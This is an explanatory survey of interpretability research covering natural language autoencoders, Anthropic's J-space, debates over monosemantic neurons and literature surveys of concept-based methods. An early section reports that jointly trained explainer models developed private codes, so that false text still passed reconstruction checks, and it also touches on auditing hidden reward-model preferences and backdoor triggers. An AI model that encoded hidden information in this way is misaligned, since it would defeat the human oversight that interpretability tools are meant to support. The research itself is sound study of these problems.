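There are several reasons for caution. The NLA started as a copy of the model under investigation, so its weights already contained some knowledge of those texts, and the verbalizer's explanations might draw on that knowledge instead of the activation. The researchers see starting from a copy as an advantage, because anyone auditing a real model could do the same. They also chose a layer where Lindsey and colleagues had already found the relevant features, and NLAs trained at a later layer mentioned specific preferences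 but not reward models. Finally, they changed an earlier study's grading rules to give credit for evidence from the model's internals, which they thought the old rules undervalued.

Auditors who could search the data from the model's first stage of training found the texts almost immediately, and the NLA did not help them further.

### Does good reconstruction mean that the text is true?

The reconstructor only needs to recover the activation, and it can do that from a false text. Suppose the verbalizer always writes "Lyon" when an activation represents Paris, and "Paris" when it represents Lyon. The reconstructor trains alongside it and can learn the swap, so the error will be as low as with the correct names. Paraphrasing the text or translating it into French won't reveal the problem, because the names stay the same.

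Such a crude swap is unlikely, since both copies start from a model that uses "Paris" in its ordinary sense. But training does little to prevent smaller errors. In early runs without the practice on summaries, some explanations turned into garbled text while the FVE kept rising. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports a more controlled test in an artificial setting where the researchers knew what was true. Verbalizers and reconstructors trained together consistently developed private codes, in which the reconstruction depended on false wording. The gap between how often claims supported the reconstruction and how often they were true ranged from 0.30 to 0.80, and two natural changes to the training did not fix it.

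Telling activations apart also takes little information. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method, could use the texts to pick the right activation out of 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. But ten yes-or-no facts are enough to distinguish 1,000 things, and even a vague or partly wrong text can easily contain that many. Chalnev concluded that the result mostly showed that the round trip worked, not that the descriptions were good. Linear probes classified the same activations better than the texts did.

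Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training while the FVE rose substantially, so better reconstruction did not make the texts more accurate. They also deleted individual claims from explanations. Removing true claims harmed the reconstruction more on average than removing false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any particular claim was true.

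An explanation's claims about the general theme are more often true than its specific details, and so are claims that recur across several tokens. For a passage about Korean historical records, one explanation gave the correct subject but named a source that the passage didn't mention. The researchers therefore read explanations for their themes and confirm important findings in other ways. They could measure accuracy only for claims about the text, so it is unknown whether the same pattern holds for claims about the model's reasoning, which are the reason for using an NLA.

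They name other limitations too. An SAE or a probe performs a simple calculation on the activation, whereas the verbalizer is a whole language model that could draw conclusions the activation doesn't contain. No one can tell which part of the activation led to a given sentence. The model may also be unable to put some information into words, such as the trigger of a hidden backdoor. NLAs also take a lot of compute. Training one for the open model Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors, even after the practice on summaries. Reading each activation means generating about 500 tokens, so covering every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens is impractical.

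### The J-space

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (July 2026) describes another method that produces words directly. It uses a small set of activation patterns, the J-space, each of which corresponds to a particular word. The researchers found these patterns with a technique based on the Jacobian, a table of derivatives that records how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. TCAV's directional derivative measures this change for one output and one direction. An active pattern doesn't mean that the model is about to write its word. Anthropic reports that Claude, when asked, can name what is in its J-space better than what is in its other representations.

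The patterns also affect the answers. The Decoder's *Claude's hidden inner monologue is now readable* describes experiments in which replacing the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the number of legs Claude gave from 8 to 6. When the researchers suppressed the J-space, Claude still wrote fluently but could no longer make multi-step inferences. Unlike an NLA, the method can't express an idea that takes a whole sentence, but it is also less likely to produce invented details.

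The paper's title refers to a theory in which conscious thought depends on a shared working memory. Anthropic claims only an analogy, as Bergmann (2026) explains in *What Anthropic's J-space research means for the future of AI*, but many readers took the paper's title as a claim that Claude is conscious.

### Goodfire's rereading of the early evidence

NLAs and dictionaries both require training a second network to interpret the first. Cammarata's October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that this is often unnecessary. Cammarata had helped create the view he now disputes, having co-written *Zoom In*, the 2020 study that made polysemantic neurons well known, and started OpenAI's project on labelling neurons automatically.

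The best-known polysemantic neuron responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, it also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while round shapes have the opposite effect. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that he revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron does detect cats and cars, which share the V shape.

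The main evidence for superposition in 2020 was a circuit in which a car detector seemed to spread its signal over several dog neurons. Cammarata and his colleagues had assumed that later neurons recovered the car from this combination, but he now says that none do. He thinks a car activates some of the same neurons as a dog because the network has many neurons for poses that cars, dogs and other objects share. He says he knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

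He attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron branches out from its original meaning during training. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". This explains why the phrases share a neuron, but someone who sees the neuron active still has to find out which of them caused it.

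Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1, the image classifier from the 2020 study. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret. He says that 99–100% of them were in his version, which had newer architectural improvements but the same size and training data. He trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Smaller ones had broader neurons, such as a single neuron for all cars where a larger network has several for different types, but their neurons did not combine unrelated things.

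This seriously challenges the idea that networks mix unrelated concepts whenever they run short of neurons. Its implications for the original network are less clear, since a change that makes neurons readable could do so by removing superposition. Cammarata replies that he also retrained the original design and found that its least readable neurons were expanding to cover related concepts. The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues still show that superposition can arise, so the dispute is about how common it is in real networks.

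### From 1.7% to 90%

The essay's main figure for language models comes from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model. A neuron in this model can have strongly positive or strongly negative values, and each extreme is a pole. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He contrasts this with OpenAI's 2023 study, which found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

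Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata also re-examined GPT-2 XL, the model from the 2023 study, with newer tools. This comparison is more useful than the earlier one, which does not show that researchers now understand 50 times as many neurons.

| | OpenAI, 2023 | Re-examination, 2026 | Audit, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 XL | GPT-2 XL | Qwen3-32B |
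| Unit | Neuron | Neuron, random sample of 500 | Neuron pole |
| Criterion | A language model can predict the neuron's activity from a written description | One main meaning | One main job, often with small related offshoots |
| Share | 1.7% | About 70% | About 90% |

Most of the increase therefore appears without any change of model, so it must come from better tools, a different criterion or both. The 2023 score was low whenever a description failed to predict the neuron's activity, so a neuron with one main meaning can still score low, for example because it responds weakly to many other things. Counting poles may also raise the share, because a neuron that has one meaning when positive and an unrelated meaning when negative counts as two poles with one meaning each.

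The last column also depends on judgement. Cammarata writes that the share varies with how one treats weak activations and what counts as one thing. For strong activations in the small samples he examined closely, he puts the share that aren't arbitrary mixtures closer to 97%. He doesn't think a single score matters much, and says he included one because early readers wanted a rough number.

### The companion paper

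In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), including Cammarata, published more systematic results in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and grouped each neuron's activity by function, meaning which earlier neurons activate it and which later ones use its output. Most neurons had one function, or one that mattered far more than the others. The researchers acknowledge that some neurons are polysemantic.

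They also found that setting the weakest 92.2% of activations to zero in the parts of the model that contain most of its neurons increased the prediction loss by only 2.9%. This supports the decision to concentrate on strong activations, though OpenAI's work on GPT-4 showed that a small change in loss can correspond to a large difference in training compute.

Finally, they had AI agents write descriptions of neurons and tested them in three ways:

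- A language model used the description to tell passages that activate the neuron from random text, with 95% accuracy.
- The researchers removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair.
- A language model used the description to write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

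The first test is fairly easy to pass. Even Gao and colleagues' overly broad label "the word *stop*" would pass it, because random text seldom contains "stop". The second is harder because the predicted values have to work in place of the neuron's real ones in the model. It also partly addresses the worry that an imaginative person can find a common theme in any set of examples, since a made-up theme would be unlikely to predict the neuron's activity on new text.

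### Reception

Some of the strongest praise came from OpenAI employees. thezvi's *I Can See Everything* quotes one who thought the essay might be remembered as a major moment in scientific history, and another who called its publication possibly one of the most important days in deep learning. Goodfire has a commercial interest in such reactions. IBTimes UK reports that investors valued the company at $1.25 billion in February 2026, and The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI had been discussing an acquisition or partnership with it. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

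Researchers in the field were more reserved. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", IBTimes UK reports. He thought the essay defined a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still looked polysemantic. thezvi also considers the work a solid contribution that is overstated in places, and warns against reading the two percentages as a like-for-like improvement.

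The companion paper partly answers the complaint about definitions, because it defines a neuron's role by its connections instead of by how similar the texts seem to a reader. According to Hindustan Times, Nanda also worries, more fundamentally, that researchers who understand part of what a neuron does can't guarantee that they understand all of it. A neuron for pointed objects, for example, might contribute to something dangerous in combination with another neuron. Cammarata's essay is more hopeful. He expects each explained neuron to narrow down what its neighbours can mean, so understanding a whole network may be easier than understanding only the parts of interest. He also suggests that this approach might be most of what researchers need, but he calls that suggestion highly speculative.

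Readable neurons would also not make every part of a model readable. Anthropic's and OpenAI's largest dictionaries describe the residual stream, which has no neurons. To interpret the stream at one point, a researcher would have to trace it back to all the neurons and attention blocks that add to it, or look for directions in it, as earlier methods do.

In another response, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) regrets that nobody knows whether the techniques apply to companies' models with unpublished designs, but considers it reasonable to expect that at least some of the work carries over. testingthewaters also recalls that the original purpose of this research was to anticipate behaviour that nobody has seen yet. A description of a neuron based on the texts that activate it in an existing collection may not cover what the neuron does on an unusual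 prompt, and the label on a dictionary feature has the same limitation.

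## How surveys have mapped the field, and where they place sparse dictionaries

Surveys of concept-based explanation describe TCAV, ACE and concept bottleneck models (CBMs) in detail, but have little or nothing on the sparse autoencoders (SAEs) that AI companies have trained since 2023. Surveys of SAEs place them in another field, mechanistic interpretability, where researchers try to reverse engineer a neural network's computations much as a programmer might reverse engineer a program.

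### Surveys of concept-based explanation

Yeh and colleagues wrote an early overview in 2022 as a chapter of a book on neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with symbolic reasoning. It concentrates on concept activation vectors (CAVs) and completeness, both of which they had helped to develop. Gesina Schwalbe's *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022) reviews much the same field under a different name. She also collected image data sets with concept labels, because methods that test named concepts need many labelled pictures.

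Jae Hee Lee co-wrote two surveys. In 2023, Lee and colleagues criticized earlier surveys for covering either vision or language, and covered both themselves. The 2024 survey, co-written with Schwalbe and others, returned to vision and looked for gaps in the research, such as concepts that involve movement. Gupta and Narayanan (2024), in *A survey on Concept-Based Approaches for Model Improvement*, also cover vision, but focus mainly on using concepts to correct a model.

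More recent surveys divide the subject further. Poeta and colleagues cover both post hoc methods and models with built-in concepts. Sinha and Zhang cover the weaknesses of models with built-in concepts. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) covers only CBMs. For comparison, the table also includes *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025).

| Survey | Works covered | Main distinction | Treatment of SAEs |
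|---|---|---|---|
| Yeh and colleagues, 2022 | Concept vectors and related methods | Testing given concepts or extracting new ones | Predates SAEs for language models |
| *Concept Embedding Analysis*, 2022 | Vision | Type, input, output and supervision of the concept model | Predates SAEs for language models |
| Lee and colleagues, 2023 | Vision and language | Single neurons or whole layers | No category for them |
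| Lee and colleagues, 2024 | Vision | Type, representation and control of concepts | Recommends trying them in vision |
| Gupta and Narayanan, 2024 | Vision | Flat or hierarchical concepts | No category for them |
| Poeta and colleagues, 2025 | Mainly peer-reviewed work from 2017 to July 2023; 42 methods in the main tables | Post hoc or by design, then with or without labelled concepts | One sentence, under emerging trends |
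| Sinha and Zhang, 2025 | Models with concepts built in | Supervised or unsupervised concepts | Outside its subject |
| Knab and colleagues, 2026 | More than 100 works on CBMs, 2020 to 2025 | Input, concept, output and training | One sentence, as a contrast to CBMs |
| Shu and colleagues, 2025 | SAEs for language models | Principles, designs and applications | The whole subject |

Many people who write these surveys also develop the methods they cover. Gabriele Ciravegna, for example, co-wrote the survey by Poeta and colleagues and helped develop three of the six methods in its category of models that learn concepts and labels together. Sinha and Zhang compare ten designs, including one that Sinha helped develop, and find that none meets all six of their criteria. These researchers know the subject well, but the space a method gets in a survey is only weak evidence of its importance.

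Survey writers also overlook each other's work. Poeta and colleagues write that no earlier survey focuses on concepts, although Schwalbe's does. Sinha and Zhang name only two surveys of concept-based explanation, one by Poeta and colleagues and one by Shams Khoozani and colleagues, although the table lists five others from 2022 to 2024. The omission of SAEs from a survey therefore does not by itself show that its writers consider them part of another field.

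At least one more general survey appeared in 2026, by Alharith and colleagues. According to Knab and colleagues, it mentions individual CBMs only briefly.

### Choosing among nine categories

Poeta and colleagues divide methods into nine categories and provide a decision tree for choosing one. For example, someone whose bird identification program keeps mistaking ravens for crows in photographs could use the tree to choose a method.

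1. Can they modify the model? They bought it from a company and can't change it, so the tree leads to post hoc methods.
2. Do they have labelled examples of concepts? Volunteers have marked thick and thin beaks in several hundred photographs, so a supervised method is possible.
3. What kind of explanation do they want? They could ask how "thick beak" affects the score for "raven", or which units in the network respond to thick beaks. They want to understand the mistakes, so they choose the effect on the score. This leads to the category that contains TCAV.

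No route through the tree has more than three questions. If the reserve trained its own network but had no labelled concepts, it could use a self-explaining neural network (SENN), which learns concepts together with the task. It could also use ProtoPNet, which compares parts of each photograph with parts of training pictures. These are all nine routes, with the number of methods that Poeta and colleagues list for each:

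| Can the user modify the model? | Labelled concepts? | Further choice | Example | Methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Effect of a concept on a class | TCAV | 5 |
| No | Yes | Concepts of single units | Network Dissection | 4 |
| No | No | None | ACE | 7 |
| Yes | Yes | Labels on the task's own data | CBM | 6 |
| Yes | Yes | Labels on other data | Post-hoc CBM | 4 |
| Yes | A few | None | GlanceNets | 3 |
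| Yes | No | Clusters of similar inputs | SENN | 4 |
| Yes | No | Prototypes | ProtoPNet | 7 |
| Yes | No, but another model can create them | None | Label-free CBM | 2 |

The post-hoc CBM replaces the last step of a trained network, so despite its name it belongs with the methods for people who can modify the model.

The tree helps users choose where to start, and all but four of the methods have public code. But its questions cover what the user has and wants, not whether the explanation will be correct. The user at the reserve would arrive at TCAV without learning that a different set of beak photographs might give a different answer. Poeta and colleagues describe this problem in a separate discussion of criticisms, which is best read alongside the tree.

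Someone with a trained language model and no labelled concepts would answer "no" twice in the tree and reach the category that contains ACE and CRAFT. An SAE starts from the same inputs and also searches a trained network's activations for recurring structure, but the kind of explanation it gives does not quite fit the category. The other methods there mostly go on to measure how much each concept matters for a class such as "raven". A language model that writes text has no such classes, and an SAE describes a layer without reference to any particular decision.

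### Counting papers on concept bottleneck models

Knab and colleagues report how many of the CBM papers they surveyed appeared each year:

| 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 11 | 33 | 50 |

These add up to 104 papers, of which 83 appeared in the last two years. Knab and colleagues attribute part of the acceleration to language models and vision-language models, which made it practical to obtain concepts without paying people to label them. The timing fits this explanation, since the number of papers tripled in the year after the first label-free methods appeared.

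Surveys in this field also become outdated quickly. Poeta and colleagues ended their search in July 2023, so they could have found at most 21 of the 104 papers. The final version of their survey appeared in 2025, and a reader could easily mistake it for a description of the field that year.

The exact numbers depend on what a surveyor counts as a CBM paper. Knab and colleagues mention two other surveys of CBMs from 2026, one covering 17 models with a focus on medical data and the other covering 36 works. The rise from year to year is probably real, because a change of definition would have to affect later years much more than earlier ones to produce it. But machine-learning research also grew in this period, and the counts don't show whether CBMs took up a larger share of it, how many people use CBMs outside research, or whether interest in CBMs grew faster than interest in SAEs.

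### What the surveys say about SAEs

In their section on emerging trends, Poeta and colleagues write that one can also view mechanistic interpretability as concept-based explanation. They give two examples in one sentence: the sparse autoencoder (SAE) from *Towards Monosemanticity* and a later work that uses SAE features to find circuits. They don't say which of their nine categories these methods belong to.

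Lee and colleagues went a little further in 2024 and recommended SAEs for a specific problem. Nearly all methods that find concepts in parts of an image assume that activations at one place in a layer correspond to the same place in the image, but this is not generally true of vision transformers, a newer type of image model. One of the solutions Lee and colleagues suggested was to train an SAE on a layer's activations, as researchers were already doing with language models. Several groups, including Fel, Lubana and colleagues in 2025, have since trained SAEs on vision models.

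Knab and colleagues mention sparse autoencoders (SAEs) among the relatives of concept bottleneck models (CBMs). They explain that an SAE finds many features in a model that has already been trained, whereas a CBM must base its predictions on a few concepts from the start.

Their taxonomy also suggests a comparison between CBMs and SAEs, which they don't make. They distinguish semantics, which is choosing the concepts and their meanings, from grounding, which is detecting those concepts in the data. In a CBM for birds, someone first decides that "black wings" is a concept, and the model then learns to detect black wings. With an SAE, training first produces a feature that responds to something, and a person or a language model then names it. The designers of a CBM therefore know what a unit should detect but have to check that it does, while the users of an SAE have a working detector but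 may have misunderstood what it detects.

The surveys of SAEs start from a different field, mechanistic interpretability. Shu and colleagues introduce SAEs as a particularly promising approach within it, and discuss how to use them to explain a language model's internal workings, steer its behaviour and develop more transparent ways of training future models. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) examines how well SAEs recover features, how interpretable those features are and how useful they are. NLP stands for natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language. The works it cites apply SAEs to following instructions, retrieving documents and analysing grammar, among other things. At least one of them, on SAEs and "concept geometry", uses the vocabulary of concept-based explanation.

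### Dates, venues and vocabulary

Poeta and colleagues' survey probably has no category for SAEs because their search ended three months before *Towards Monosemanticity* appeared. Timing doesn't explain why their section on trends gives SAEs only one sentence, since that section cites several works from 2024, when the companies' large dictionaries were already attracting attention.

They also concentrated on peer-reviewed work from leading conferences and journals, whereas Anthropic published its main SAE papers on its own website. They acknowledge that this rule may have excluded relevant work, though they made an exception for influential works that the reviewed papers cited. Cunningham and colleagues' SAE paper would have met the peer-review rule because it appeared at ICLR, one of the conferences in the search, but it came out in 2024, too late for the survey.

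Vocabulary may have mattered as much. One example query from Poeta and colleagues searches for papers that contain "concept-based" or "prototype" together with a term such as "interpretability". SAE researchers usually write about "features", so a search like this would miss many of their papers even with a later end date. Lee and colleagues describe an older case, in which vision researchers say "CAV" and NLP researchers say "probe" for nearly the same thing. The main difference, according to Lee and colleagues, is that a CAV separates one concept from everything else, while a probe often chooses between several labels.

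The two fields also study different models. Of the 42 methods in Poeta and colleagues' tables, 37 work on images and six on text, with three counted in both. The surveys by Schwalbe, by Gupta and Narayanan, and by Lee and colleagues (2024) cover only vision, while SAEs became popular through language models. This difference explains much of the gap up to 2024 but less of it since, because researchers now train SAEs on image models too.

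A difference in aims seems likely to last longer. All 42 methods are for classification, though one also handles regression and another clustering. The typical user in these surveys wants to know why a model made a particular kind of decision. Poeta and colleagues found most applications in medicine, such as checking whether a network that diagnoses skin cancer uses the same signs as dermatologists. Researchers who train SAEs more often want to break a model into parts before they know which decision they will ask about. Some do this because they hope to find dangerous behaviour that nobody has seen yet.

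Knab and colleagues wrote only one sentence about SAEs in the most recent survey because their subject is models with concepts built in, whereas an SAE explains a finished model. Neither the date nor the place of publication can explain the brief treatment, since SAEs were well known by May 2026 and the survey cites one of Anthropic's reports. Dates and venues probably explain the surveys from around 2023 fairly well, but differences in aims and subject matter explain more about later surveys.

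The aims overlap somewhat, however. Anthropic's attribution graphs explain single decisions, and ACE searches for concepts without a predefined list. A single survey could cover all of these methods, but its main categories could not depend on the model having classes.

### The meanings of "mechanistic"

There may also be a social explanation. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, describe how research on interpreting language models came to have two communities that used similar methods but often ignored each other. They found that people use the term "mechanistic interpretability" in four ways:

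- for research that identifies causal mechanisms inside a network, which explain how it gets from its input to its output
- for any research on a network's internals, such as its activations or weights
- for any research by members of the mechanistic interpretability community
- for all research on interpreting AI, especially language models

The two technical meanings of "mechanistic" don't separate SAEs from concept-based explanation. If all research on internals is mechanistic, then so are TCAV, ACE and Network Dissection, since they all examine activations. If the term requires a causal mechanism, a labelled SAE feature doesn't qualify until researchers have shown what happens when they change it. Only the definition by community separates SAEs from TCAV.

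Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" and first used it publicly in 2020, while he was studying image classifiers at OpenAI. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that he wanted to distinguish his study of circuits from saliency maps, which were drawing increasing criticism. Kim and colleagues had proposed TCAV for much the same reason. Both lines of research began with image classifiers, as alternatives to saliency maps.

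They moved apart when Olah and others turned to language models in 2021. NLP researchers had been studying the insides of such models for years. They had held a popular workshop, BlackboxNLP, since 2018, and had worked on sparse representations since at least that year. But the newcomers often came from outside NLP, or even outside machine learning, and many had taken up the subject because they thought AI might threaten humanity's existence.

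Until mid-2023, researchers in this community shared most of their work on blogs and internet forums, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops. Some argued against publishing it because they feared it would help others build more dangerous systems. This period ended almost exactly when Poeta and colleagues' search did. A survey of conference papers and journals up to July 2023 would therefore have missed most of the community's work, whatever its subject.

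Many NLP researchers didn't know that the new community existed. When its members began to publish at conferences, some NLP researchers complained that the newcomers were reinventing existing tools. Saphra and Wiegreffe also illustrate how hard it was to draw a boundary, using a popular guide that Neel Nanda wrote in 2022. Nanda counted activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another, as mechanistic, but not the paper he credited with the technique. He wrote that the field "feels distinct" and attributed this to its culture and taste in research.

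Saphra and Wiegreffe classify papers by their lead authors' background, not by their methods, so their evidence for two social groups is stronger than their evidence for a scientific difference. That evidence includes social media posts in which NLP researchers complained about the newcomers. They also write about language models and discuss vision mainly as the place where the term originated, so the claim that concept-based explanation became separate from SAE research for similar reasons is an inference. It seems reasonable for the publication habits, which would have hidden the work from vision researchers too. There is less evidence that concept-based and SAE researchers were ever in conflict, and the surveys contain no such complaints.

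### The cost of the separation, and the people who bridge it

As a result, each group probably has to discover the same problems for itself. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues used a randomisation test to expose a weakness in some saliency maps. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, NLP researchers found in 2018 and 2019 that, without proper controls, many probes seemed to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones. For SAEs, Bricken and colleagues tried a similar control in 2023, and Heap and colleagues compared scores for trained and random models in 2025.

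Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that other criticisms of probes also apply to SAEs, including the lack of causal evidence. They recommend experiments that change the activations, which NLP researchers had adopted to address this problem in probes, but note that such experiments are resource-intensive, as they had been in earlier studies of single neurons.

The communities seem to be becoming less separate. In 2024, Saphra and Wiegreffe wrote that the BlackboxNLP workshop had struggled to attract people from mechanistic interpretability, but *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* cites papers on SAEs from the seventh and eighth workshops, so some of this research now appears there. Saphra and Wiegreffe also observe that many NLP researchers have begun to call their work mechanistic, partly because the term attracts students and funding. This makes it harder to tell from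 a paper's title which community it comes from.

Some researchers have worked on both sides for years. Martin Wattenberg co-wrote the TCAV paper and a 2021 study of misleading interpretations of neurons in the language model BERT. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite the 2021 study on polysemantic neurons. Zhengxuan Wu, the first author of AxBench, earlier helped create CEBaB, a collection of restaurant reviews that people edited to change one concept at a time, such as the food or the service. Poeta and colleagues discuss CEBaB as part of concept-based explanation. AxBench later compared SAE features with methods closely related to the CAV on the same tasks, which no survey in the table had done.

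Thomas Fel's work connects the two fields most directly. He developed CRAFT, and in 2023 he and his colleagues showed that SAEs solve the same factorisation problem as earlier concept-extraction methods. A survey that grouped methods mainly by the problem they solve would put ACE, CRAFT and the companies' dictionaries in one category. Lee and colleagues came close to this in 2024 by describing clustering, PCA and NMF as forms of matrix factorisation, but they discussed SAEs several pages later, as a technique from language models that vision researchers might try.
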